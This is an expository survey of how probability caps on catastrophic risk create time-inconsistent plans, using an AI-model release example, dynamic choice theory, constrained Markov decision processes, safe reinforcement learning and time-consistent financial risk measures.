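|---|---|---|---|
| To each result, from the start | Limited release, as planned | Context-independence | −0.32 |
| To the whole plan, throughout | Full release, as planned | Consequentialism | 0 |
| To the whole plan at first, then afresh to the result | Limited release, contrary to plan | Time consistency | −0.32, though the plan promised 0 |

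Under a per-result cap, the developer may release the model fully if there will be no test, but if there will be one, it is not allowed to plan a full release after every result. Both plans make full release certain and carry a 0.08% probability of catastrophe. The developer treats them differently only because, with a test, it will know more when it acts.

A cap on the whole plan can allow the developer to fully release a model it knows to be dangerous, because the test could have shown the model to be benign. If the developer had the same evidence but no earlier plan, the 0.1% cap would forbid the release.

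### Plans that the planner expects to abandon

Economists studied planned choices that people later reverse long before they connected the problem with independence. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and may revise the plan at any date. The consumer will keep to the original plan in general only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise the relative importance of two future dates changes as they approach. Similarly, a constant penalty per unit of risk, which a cap doesn't provide, keeps plans for decisions about catastrophe consistent over time.

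Strotz thought that a consumer who foresaw the conflict would either bind himself in advance or choose the best plan that he would actually follow. The economist Peter Hammond later illustrated the problem with a person who is considering an addictive drug. She would prefer to take it for a while and then stop, but if she starts, she will no longer want to stop. A myopic person follows her current preference at each point, so she starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person foresees that she would not stop and never starts. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a further possibility, resolute choice, in which she takes the drug and then stops because that was her plan.

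A myopic developer sees no harm in the free test, because it plans to release the model fully whatever the result. It takes the test and then switches to limited release if the result is "dangerous". A sophisticated developer foresees that it would switch, so it refuses the test and releases the model fully. A resolute developer can take the test, but releases the model fully whatever the result. The sophisticated and resolute developers both expect a benefit of 10 and run a risk of 0.08%, twenty times the myopic developer's risk.

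A myopic developer can be exploited, however. Suppose it has signed up for option A in the example with option C, and someone offers to swap A for B for a small fee. The developer's overall risk is 0.152%, which exceeds the cap, so it pays. If it then learns that it won't have to take C, A is within the cap again and brings 4 more units of benefit than B, so the developer pays a second fee to switch back and ends up with what it started with, minus two fees. If it does have to take C, it has paid one fee for nothing. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence.

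Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that money pumps matter much in practice, because victims may notice and stop trading, and competition between exploiters would push the fees towards zero. But even a tiny fee shows that the developer will pay to undo an exchange it has just paid for, when the only change is that a possible event didn't happen.

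A sophisticated developer would foresee switching back to A, so it would not pay for an exchange it could reverse. It might instead pay someone to make the exchange irreversible. McClennen argued that sophisticated choosers can end up paying for such help when they could do better, whatever happened, by keeping to the plan without it. His argument assumes that people can keep to such a plan, as he acknowledges in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his book. Etchart-Vincent notes that the few experiments available in 2002 found that people mostly behaved as consequentialists and abandoned their plans.

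### Risks that someone has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offered a way to keep to the plan without willpower. In his view, people who violate independence have no reason to accept consequentialism. A risk they ran that didn't materialise has been "borne", like something they have consumed, but it is still relevant to what they should do next. Lotito treats this as substantially the same solution as McClennen's.

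In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift, and asks for another toss. His mother refuses because he has already had his chance. Her refusal violates consequentialism, but few people would think it unreasonable.

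A developer that reasons as she does can work out how much risk the original plan leaves for each branch. In the release example, a benign model uses none of the 0.1%, so all of it is available for the 8% of cases in which the model is dangerous. Dividing 0.1% by 8% gives a limit of 1.25% after a "dangerous" result, which allows full release, at 1%. In the option C example, the chance of C uses 0.08 of the 0.1 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 0.02 by 80% gives a limit of 0.025% if the developer doesn't have to take C. B is within this limit but A is not, so the developer sticks with B and the money pump fails.

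These limits keep the plan consistent but are hard to justify to someone who faces the risk. Benjamin really had a fair chance, which was valuable, and this explains why his mother owes him no second toss. But the people exposed to a dangerous model are no safer because the test could have shown it to be benign. They might have accepted the risk of only 0.08% that they faced before the test for the sake of the benefits, as a defender of the plan could argue, but that doesn't explain why the developer should ignore the result now that it can still reduce the risk.

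Held and Schreyer add an objection about accountability. If later decision-makers can justify a high risk by pointing to how careful they would have been in other circumstances, nobody can prove them wrong. The limit also depends on when the plan began. A developer that adopts the 0.1% cap the day before the test is allowed to fully release a model that turns out to be dangerous, while one that adopts it the day after is not, even with the same model and evidence.

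LaValle, who had analysed capped problems in the 1980s, pointed out a practical difficulty in the same *Commentaries* as Sobel. Someone who violates independence can't simplify a decision by replacing its distant branches with a summary. To be confident in her first choice, she needs a plan that covers everything she cares about in the future. A developer with a whole-plan cap would similarly need to know how much risk every other branch will use before it could work out what it may do on any one branch.

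### Is it irrational to refuse the test?

The explanation depends partly on who imposes the cap. In the same *Commentaries*, Kelsey described someone who refuses a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying medical insurance. Kelsey considered this rational but irrelevant to Wakker's argument, because the information takes options away. A regulator's cap can also take an option away, since a "dangerous" result makes full release illegal. A developer that cares only about benefits then has an ordinary reason to avoid the test, and the regulator has a good reason to require it.

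Refusing free information is harder to defend if the developer chose the cap to avoid a catastrophe. Held and Schreyer deny that someone with this aim would refuse it. They consider a climate planner who must meet a probability limit after every result. Learning may raise the planner's costs, but it also makes the limit stricter and so reduces the risk. The higher costs alone therefore don't show that the planner is worse off.

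This criticism is fair to anyone who treats the −0.32 in the release example as the full value of the test. Suppose the developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of L units of benefit and maximises the expected total. For any L between about 421 and 5,263, it makes the same choices as a developer with a per-result cap. Without the test it chooses full release, and with the test it chooses limited release only after a "dangerous" result. If L is 1,000, it expects 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 without the test and 9.68 − 0.04 = 9.64 with it, so the test is worth 0.44. A developer with these values would be wrong to refuse the test because of the 0.32 units of lost benefit.

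But the test has positive value for this developer because the developer weighs the harm of a catastrophe against benefits, which a cap alone doesn't require. Held and Schreyer suggest that someone might prefer to meet a limit under several sets of probabilities rather than only one. That preference is coherent but goes beyond the cap, and the developer would still have to decide how much benefit to give up for it.

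Nor does learning always reduce the risk. Suppose that a free test is equally likely to give a reassuring or a worrying result, and that the developer has three options:

| Option | Benefit | Risk after a reassuring result | Risk after a worrying result | Risk without the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 11 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| Standard release | 10 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Fallback | 5 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

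Without the test, the 0.1% cap rules out broad release, so the developer chooses standard release, which has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 0.06%. With the test and a per-result cap, it chooses broad release after a reassuring result and the fallback after a worrying one. Its expected benefit falls to 8 and its overall risk rises to 0.10%. If the developer knows that it will apply the cap to each result, it should refuse the test however it weighs benefits against risk. Held and Schreyer's reply works for the release example, where the test can only make the developer more cautious, but the reply does not defend per-result caps in general.

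*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2013) argues that information has a value of at least zero even without expected utility, as long as accepting it doesn't compromise other information the decision-maker was expecting. This can't hold for a cap that applies separately to each result. In the same example, the developer was expecting no other information, but the test still reduces its benefit by 2 units and adds to the risk.

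Some philosophers question whether a loss of this kind can show that anyone is irrational. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the argument that people who violate requirements like independence do badly by their own standards. According to the paper, the argument fails if a person's attitudes to risky prospects are part of what she ultimately wants. A developer might value for its own sake keeping the risk, as judged on current evidence, within the cap, as someone might value keeping a promise. If it refuses the test and releases the model fully, it stays within the cap and gets the full benefit of 10, so it has everything it wants. But if it adopted the cap only to prevent catastrophes, refusing the test works against that purpose, because it accepts twenty times the risk for 0.32 units of benefit.

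## Plans that reverse in constrained Markov decision processes, 1989 to the present

The developer in the release example faces one test and one decision, but a robot or a spacecraft may make thousands of decisions and learn something before each. Engineers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, and when they add a limit on risk, the same reversals occur. They have tried several ways of restating the limit at later steps so that later decisions still follow the original plan, but each has a drawback.

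### Bellman's principle and what a limit does to it

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

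The mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality holds that the best policy from the starting state is also the best from every state it can lead to. If V*(x) is the highest expected total reward from state x, then

V*(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + E[ V*(x′) ] }

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward for action a and x′ is the next state. This lets a planner work backwards, solving the last step first. The principle holds because the value of a plan is an average over the branches it might follow. If one branch had a better continuation, switching to it would raise the average, so the original plan could not have been the best.

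A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, usually called a cost, and requires its expected total or long-run average to stay within a limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give the example of a wireless transmitter that minimizes power use while keeping its average delay below a bound. A probability cap fits the same model because, if the cost is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of the event.

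The limit undermines the argument for Bellman's principle. Switching one branch to a better continuation still raises the expected reward but may push the expected cost over the limit, so the planner can no longer judge each branch on its own.

### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the best policy under such a limit can violate Bellman's principle. In his example, the process starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or to a group of states called chain 1, whatever the agent does. At y, the agent chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. Once the process enters a chain, it stays there. Each chain contains some bad states, and the expected share of time in bad states may be at most 0.125.

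| Chain | How the process enters it | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from x | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Action a at y | $10 | 0.05 or less |
| 3 | Action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

If the agent plans to choose b, its expected share of bad time is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. This is over the limit, so it must plan to choose a. For an agent that starts at y, b gives a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and yields twice the reward of a. So an agent that starts at x and reaches y, having learned only that it did not enter chain 1, will abandon its plan and choose b if it applies the 0.125 limit afresh.

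Reapplying the cap made the developer more cautious in the release example, but here it makes the agent bolder. An agent that always behaves this way spends an average of 15% of its time in bad states, above the limit of 12.5%.

The example depends on chains that cannot reach one another. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows that a common control problem also belongs to this class of model. In that problem, a system must reach a goal while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe region below a limit.

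### The remaining risk allowance

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, showed that Haviv's original policy remains optimal at y if the limit there changes in the right way. Let q be the limit at the start, p the probability of reaching y, w the expected share of bad time if the process goes elsewhere, and W the expected share from y onwards. The original limit requires

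p · W + (1 − p) · w ≤ q

and solving for W gives

W ≤ [ q − (1 − p) · w ] / p

The right-hand side is the remaining risk allowance at y. In Haviv's example it is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05. Chain 1 uses 0.1 of the original 0.125, and the remaining 0.025 goes to a branch that occurs half the time. Action a is within this allowance, but b is not.

The original policy is optimal under the new limit. Suppose another policy earned more from y and kept the share of bad time there to 0.05. The agent could have planned from the start to use that policy at y and change nothing elsewhere. That plan would have met the 0.125 limit and earned more than the original plan, contradicting the original plan's optimality.

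Chong and colleagues instead prove the result using a penalty per unit of bad time. They assume that there is a penalty at which the best policy under the limit also maximises reward minus the total penalty when there is no limit. They then show that the same penalty works at every state the policy can reach. The penalty therefore stays the same from x to y, even though the limit tightens from 0.125 to 0.05. This fits the earlier finding that a constant penalty per unit of risk keeps plans consistent.

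When the developer reasoned like Machina's mother, the same formula gave it a 1.25% limit after a "dangerous" result. The formula is also open to the same objection. Chong and colleagues suspected that it would not satisfy Haviv, because the limit at y still depends on a chain that the process can no longer enter.

### An allowance that is too generous

The allowance at y was stricter than the original limit. In an unlikely state it can be much looser, as Chong and colleagues show with a lottery. Someone wants to keep the chance of going broke before retirement to at most 0.3. If she wins, she can save the money or squander it, and if she loses, she can save or buy a yacht she can't afford. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a version with these figures:

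| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and saves | 30 | 0.05 |
| Wins and squanders | 50 | 1 |
| Loses and saves | 10 | 0.2 |
| Loses and overspends | 20 | 0.4 |

Suppose she has a 10% chance of winning and plans to save if she loses. Her allowance after a win is (0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 1.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this doesn't limit her. If she plans to squander any winnings, her overall risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the cap, and her expected enjoyment is 14. Saving in both cases gives only 12. (Chow and Pavone present saving in both cases as the best plan under the cap, but by their own figures, squandering after a win is better.) The allowance grows as a win becomes less likely, so the cap lets her ruin herself after winning because the win was unlikely, regardless of her wealth.

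The result depends on the choices being all or nothing. Constrained Markov decision processes often allow an agent to randomise, which would help here. Overspending after a loss adds 10 units of enjoyment for 0.2 of extra risk, while squandering a win adds 20 for 0.95, so the yacht is a better use of spare risk. If she saves after a win and overspends with a probability of about 64% after a loss, her overall risk is exactly 0.3 and her expected enjoyment is 17.75. Randomising stops her from squandering a win but creates a different problem, because under this plan she accepts a risk of 0.4 more than half the time after a loss.

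### Limits that hold on every path

Haviv's own remedy was to require the limit to hold with probability one, on every path the process can take, rather than on average across branches. K. W. Ross and R. Varadarajan had studied such limits in 1989, for processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A policy meets such a limit at the start exactly when it meets the limit at every state it can reach, so reaching a state never changes which policies are permitted there.

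Chong and colleagues measure risk in the lottery as the share of time spent broke. An every-path limit then stops the winner from squandering her money. They also describe a variant in which both the winner and the loser have the option to buy a yacht, and the limit sensibly allows only the winner to do so.

Limits that must hold on every path work better for frequencies than for one-off disasters. A process can spend 10% of its time in bad states on every path, whereas a catastrophe either happens on a path or doesn't. A limit below one catastrophe per path would therefore forbid every option with any chance of catastrophe. The per-result cap is the nearest workable equivalent for a probability.

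An every-path limit leaves the agent with no permitted policy in Haviv's example, because half of all paths enter chain 1, where the share of bad time is 0.2 whatever the agent does. Haviv noticed this but offered no solution. Chong and colleagues propose setting a separate limit for each chain and dropping the one for chain 1, since no decision at y affects whether the process enters it. Action b is then best from both x and y, and the reversal disappears. In general, they advise limiting only the consequences of decisions.

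This is reasonable for someone who wants to judge the agent's conduct, but it doesn't protect someone who cares about total exposure. With action b the process spends 15% of its time in bad states, which is more than the 12.5% chosen as a tolerable total. The proposal also leaves earlier decisions to separate limits. If the agent could influence at x whether the process enters chain 1, the limit at y would still exclude chain 1, so the choice at x would need its own limit. A separate limit for each branch is a per-result cap, so information can again have negative value, as in the release example.

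### Algorithms that track the allowance

Most algorithms that enforce a whole-plan cap treat the chain 1 problem as a matter of bookkeeping. Chow and Pavone attach the remaining allowance, which they call the "risk-to-go", to the state. Let V(x, r) be the best expected reward from state x with allowance r. At each step the algorithm chooses an action a and also decides what allowance r′ to give each possible next state:

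V(x, r) = max over a and r′ of { r(x, a) + E[ V(x′, r′(x′)) ] }

subject to: immediate risk of a + E[ r′(x′) ] ≤ r

(Their version minimises a cost, and can replace the average in the second line with other measures of risk.) Bellman's principle holds again for these enlarged states. The best action at y now depends on whether the allowance is 0.05 or 0.125. The plan no longer reverses, but only because the agent keeps to an allowance that still reflects chain 1.

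Chow and Pavone also derive a formula for updating the allowance. The allowance in each next state is the plan's risk from that state plus the unused part of the overall cap. If the lottery player plans to save whether she wins or loses, her overall risk is 0.185 and 0.115 is unused. Her allowance is then 0.165 after a win and 0.315 after a loss, which average 0.3 when weighted by their probabilities. Neither allowance permits the riskier choice, so a player who keeps to them will not squander a win. Her expected enjoyment is 2 units lower than under the plan that uses more of the cap.

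Some algorithms track a different quantity with a similar name. When the bad event is that total damage, fuel use or spending exceeds some amount, these algorithms record how much more the agent can incur before that happens. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains that a fixed cap on the probability of such an event is not time consistent, and that the capped problem has no step-by-step Bellman equation unless the state includes the cost so far.

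Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, supply such an equation. If b is the budget left before the event occurs, the probability of the event from state s at step h is

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − cost of a, h + 1)

with q equal to 1 at the end if the budget has run out and 0 if it hasn't. This makes the probability easy to compute, but the cap still applies only to the probability at the start. A planner who reapplied it halfway through could still reverse the plan. Lu and Yi's main concern is how much data a learner needs when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Part of their answer grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin between the policy's risk and the cap. Halving the margin therefore quadruples that part of the data requirement, and they prove that no method can avoid this.

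The problem is simpler when the total cost must stay within its limit with certainty. In *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, Piunovskiy (2006) showed how to turn this case into an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve. Yu and colleagues describe a 2022 method with the same aim, Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state and imposes an infinite penalty once the budget is exceeded.

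Probability limits are popular in robotics, and Chow and Pavone point out that planners there usually assess risk only from the start of a mission. One example is *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a spacecraft learns to choose viewpoints for inspecting another object in orbit without entering a keep-out zone around it. At every risk budget tested, the spacecraft entered the zone no more often than the budget allowed. Its rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the 0.38% achieved by a planner that knew the true relative position. Because these are averages over many runs, they show that the whole-plan cap held, but not whether the risk was concentrated in situations where the spacecraft could have recognised that it was above the cap.

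### A rover that knowingly drives over rocks

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) studied such situations in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see the true state and has to rely on probabilities it updates from noisy observations. Their example is a rover that must pass through one of two tunnels and keep its expected wheel damage to at most 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

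If the sensor reports rocks, the expected damage in A rises to 8, and if it reports none, it falls to 2. The average is 5, so the rover may plan to take A whatever the sensor reports, and this is the best plan under the limit. After a report of rocks, the rover drives into A, where the expected damage is 8, although B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They also measured how much reward a rover loses by reversing its plan. In a simplified version of the problem, the plan to take A regardless would earn a reward of 12 if carried out, while committing to B at the start would earn 10. A rover that began with the first plan and replanned after each observation earned only 6.12 on average. Like the myopic developer, it chose its first step to suit a plan it would not carry out.

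Their alternative applies a limit after every history of actions and observations:

expected cost so far + expected future cost ≤ original limit

Only costs on the route the agent has taken count against the limit, not those on routes it might have taken. The experiments compared the algorithm with a standard solver on six simulated tasks, including versions of the tunnel problem, a game of guessing which door hides a tiger, and a task in which a rover collects rock samples on maps of different sizes. Each cell in the results table shows the average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the expected cost up to that point exceeded the limit.

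| Task | Standard plan | Standard solver, replanning at each step | Limit after every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock samples, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock samples, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock samples, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
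| Full tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The standard plan's violation rates of 36% to 75% measure how often an agent under a whole-plan cap exceeds the stricter limit on the route it actually takes. They aren't solver failures, because the standard plan was never meant to satisfy that limit. Replanning reduced the reward in five of the six tasks and still left violations in five. Planning under the stricter limit eliminated violations but earned less than the standard plan in every task. In the tiger game, the average reward fell from −1.69 to −5.75. In the other five tasks, the reduction ranged from under 2% on the medium rock-sample map to 39% on the large one.

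*Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) used this approach as a baseline in problems where an agent must diagnose a fault while its resources run down. The approach stayed within the permitted failure rate, but it set its limits at the initial state and did not adapt them when the agent's options changed. A planner that rechecked the limit at each state it reached recovered more often. Two other planners spent their resources on diagnosis without this check, and their failure rates reached 25% to 40% in tests with sudden shocks.

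### Safe reinforcement learning in 2026

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from experience or recorded data instead of calculating it from known probabilities. An obvious way to keep such an agent safe is to give it a cost budget and subtract each cost as it occurs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and uses the remaining budget and time to set a maximum cost for the next action.

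Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, show that subtracting each cost from the remaining budget can fail when outcomes are random and the limit applies to an expected total. For example, an agent with a budget of 6 might take an action with zero cost that leads, with equal probability, to a state where the lowest achievable expected cost is 2 or to one where it is 8. The average is 5, so the plan is within budget. But subtraction leaves the agent with a budget of 6 in both states, and it has no permitted action in the worse one.

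Their solution is to give each state the minimum it needs plus the spare budget, which here is 1. The two states receive 3 and 9, which average 6. With discounting, the rule is

new budget = minimum cost from the next state + (old budget − minimum cost of the chosen action and what follows) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. They prove that an agent which follows this rule always has a permitted action and meets the original limit on average. The rule has the same form as Chow and Pavone's update, and in the lottery it gives the same allowances of 0.165 and 0.315. It may exclude some policies that the original limit would permit. It would not satisfy Haviv either, since the allowance at y could not exceed 0.05.

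Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated tasks in three groups, covering robot control and driving, with costs scaled so that the limit was 1. Its average costs in the three groups were 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81. Of the four rival methods in the main comparison, only one also stayed below 1 in every group, and it earned a lower average reward in all three. Individual results varied widely, however. On one task the mean cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some results were well over the limit.

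Yu and colleagues' algorithm for tasks that never end adds the cumulative violation so far to the state and penalizes further violations more heavily as the total rises, up to a maximum rate. The total violation over T steps then grows roughly with √T, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that has built up unused allowance can use it later without a penalty, as under a whole-plan cap. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't get trapped in one of several separate groups of states, which rules out Haviv's example.

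The past can still matter when every continuation has its own limit, even though such limits might seem to prevent reversals by removing any need to refer to other branches. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies limits of this kind, in which the expected future cost after every possible history must not exceed a number set for the current state. In one example where the past matters, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where the agent can take a safe action with no reward or a risky one with a reward and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two states.

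An agent that started in state 1 must plan to take the safe action in state 3, while one that started in state 2 may plan to take the risky one. A policy that depends only on the current state must always take the safe action there, and earns nothing. But if an agent from state 1 reaches state 3 and considers only the limit there, it will abandon its plan and take the risky action, which is permitted and earns more. A limit on every continuation therefore allows reversals when the limit's value varies between states. To keep its plan, the agent has to remember its earlier commitment.

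Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that ignores history is NP-hard, but they give an efficient algorithm for policies that use history. For each state, the algorithm calculates which combinations of future reward and future cost the agent can achieve within the limits. It starts with a range that includes every possible combination and repeatedly removes those that no action can achieve. The agent then keeps one target combination and updates it after each move. This target serves the same purpose as the remaining allowance, because an agent in state 3 can use it to determine whether its earlier commitments leave room for the risky action.

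## Time-consistent risk measures in finance and control

The algorithms for constrained decision processes keep a plan consistent over time by adjusting the limit at each step. Researchers in finance have mostly changed the risk measure instead. They began with value at risk, a measure used in banking. Limiting it amounts to capping a probability. For example, a bank that limits a position's 90% value at risk to $50 million caps its chance of losing more than $50 million at 10%.

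### Two positions that change places overnight

*Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) showed that value-at-risk assessments made at different times can conflict. Suppose a bank must choose between positions A and B. Tomorrow it will learn whether the market is calm or stressed, with each equally likely. The losses (in millions of dollars) will follow the day after.

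| Position | Loss in a calm market | Loss in a stressed market | 90% value at risk today | Tomorrow, if calm | Tomorrow, if stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 with a 15% chance, otherwise 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 90 with a 30% chance, otherwise 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Today, A has a 7.5% chance of losing 100, which is too small to affect its value at risk, while B has a 15% chance of losing 90, which is large enough to count. A therefore looks much safer today, but B will look safer tomorrow whatever the market does. A bank that wants the lower value at risk will choose A today, knowing that it will prefer B tomorrow.

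Value at risk does have a weaker kind of consistency. Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera (2016), in *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures*, show that a position that is acceptable in every state tomorrow is also acceptable today. This follows from the same averaging that makes any plan within the per-result cap also satisfy the whole-plan cap.

Tail value at risk lacks even this property. It is the average result over a chosen worst share of cases, so it reflects how bad those cases are. *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with six equally likely results. If the market rises, the position returns −10, 12 or 14. If it falls, the position returns −20, 22 or 22. A supervisor accepts the position if the worst two-thirds of its results average at least zero.

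Tomorrow the supervisor will accept the plan in either market, because −10 and 12 average 1 in one market and −20 and 22 average 1 in the other. Today the supervisor rejects it, because the worst four of the six results are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which average −1. The verdicts differ because today's calculation leaves out both 22s, while tomorrow's leave out one 22 and the 14. Under a tail limit, a plan can therefore pass tomorrow in every market and still fail today, which cannot happen under a probability cap.

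A limit on variance can even make a planner seek losses. In an example from Chow and Pavone, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the variance of the total cost must stay below 25. The planner can't always pay 10 at the second step, because the total would then be 10 or 20, with a variance of exactly 25. Instead, the planner pays 20 at the second step if the first cost nothing and 10 otherwise, so the total is always 20.

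### Rankings and impossible scenarios

Artzner and many others define time consistency by how a risk measure ranks positions. If two positions have the same results until tomorrow, and the first is at least as risky as the second in every situation that can arise then, the first must also be at least as risky today. Value at risk fails this test in the bank's example.

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, defines time consistency in terms of decisions instead. An optimal decision should not depend on scenarios that the planner already knows cannot happen. At each point the planner needs an objective that depends only on what can still happen, and the rest of the original plan must be optimal for that objective.

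Shapiro applies this test to a planner who minimises today's cost plus the tail value at risk of each later cost. The planner can solve the problem step by step by adding variables that mark where each tail begins. But the planner has to set those variables at the start, using every scenario, and they continue to influence decisions after some scenarios have become impossible. A step-by-step equation therefore does not guarantee consistency in Shapiro's sense. The remaining risk allowance fails the test for the same reason. Shapiro adds that a plan that fails the test can still be carried out.

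When there is a cap, a problem can meet one definition of time consistency and fail the other. The probability of losing more than 50 is an average over tomorrow's states, so it never reverses a ranking. A's probability is lower than B's today, and tomorrow it will be lower in a stressed market and equal in a calm one. The expected share of bad time in Haviv's example is also an average, but the plan there still reverses, because the amount of bad time a fixed limit allows on one branch depends on the amount on the others. Chow and Pavone note that a problem with a risk limit can be time-inconsistent even if the risk measures in its objective and limit are both time-consistent.

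Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the principle that a good plan should stay good "rather vague" because it does not specify which criterion applies at each later stage. For example, it does not determine whether the AI developer, after a "dangerous" result, should apply its original 0.1% cap or the 1.25% allowance that its plan left for that branch.

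### Building the measure backwards

The usual way to make a risk measure consistent is to calculate it from the end. The bank first works out the value at risk that it would report in each of tomorrow's states. It then treats those figures as if they were losses and takes the value at risk of them. With ρ for the one-period measure and L for the final loss, the recursion is:

R(T) = L

R(t) = ρ( R(t+1), given what is known at t )

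Tomorrow's figure is 10 or 100 with equal probability for A, and 0 or 90 with equal probability for B. The 90% value at risk of these gambles is 100 for A and 90 for B, so A is now riskier today as well as tomorrow.

This works because ρ never assigns less risk to a larger loss. If A's figure is higher than B's in every state tomorrow, the calculation for A starts from higher numbers and can't produce a lower result.

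Artzner and colleagues explain when coherent measures satisfy the recursion. Under a coherent measure, larger losses mean more risk, a sure gain lowers risk by its own amount, doubling a position doubles its risk, and the risk of two positions combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Every coherent measure that meets a technical continuity condition equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability assignments. The recursion holds exactly when that set contains every assignment made by following one member up to some date and another from then on.

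The tail measure over the worst two-thirds of results fails this condition. Its set contains the assignments that give no result more than 1.5 times its normal probability. Joining two of them can give a result 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its normal probability, which puts the joined assignment outside the set. The nested version allows such combinations. In the example with six results, it takes the tail average of 1 and 1, so the supervisor accepts the position both today and tomorrow.

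Cheridito and Stadje proposed nested versions of both measures. Nested value at risk is time-consistent but not coherent, while nested tail value at risk is both. *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation* (2015) studies nested value at risk in models where market volatility depends on its recent past. According to the paper, ordinary value at risk is not time-consistent even in a model that itself works step by step.

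Nested measures also help an investor who weighs expected return against risk. According to *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018), the rest of an efficient plan stays efficient at later dates, meaning that no alternative is strictly better on both return and risk. This holds even when the measure is nested value at risk. An investor with a fixed risk limit might still switch plans later, since many plans can be efficient at once.

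Traders can also keep ordinary value at risk and re-evaluate their limit over time. Earlier models suggested that such limits increase exposure in some states and make extreme losses more likely. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* attributes these findings to the models being static or dynamically inconsistent, and finds that the concerns do not apply in a dynamically consistent model. This result is more encouraging for a trader, who can adjust a portfolio repeatedly, than for a developer making a single release that it can't undo.

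### Nested limits in control problems

Chow and Pavone (2013), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, put a nested measure into the limit of a Markov decision process. If d(t) is the harm at step t, the agent minimises its expected cost subject to

d(0) + ρ( d(1) + ρ( d(2) + … ) ) ≤ r

Each ρ is coherent and depends only on the current state and what can follow it. The algorithm first finds the lowest risk the agent can achieve from each state, because no workable limit can be lower. It then tracks the remaining risk allowance, using ρ in place of the average. This second stage is hard because the planner must choose a set of limits at every step, and the resulting problem is generally not convex.

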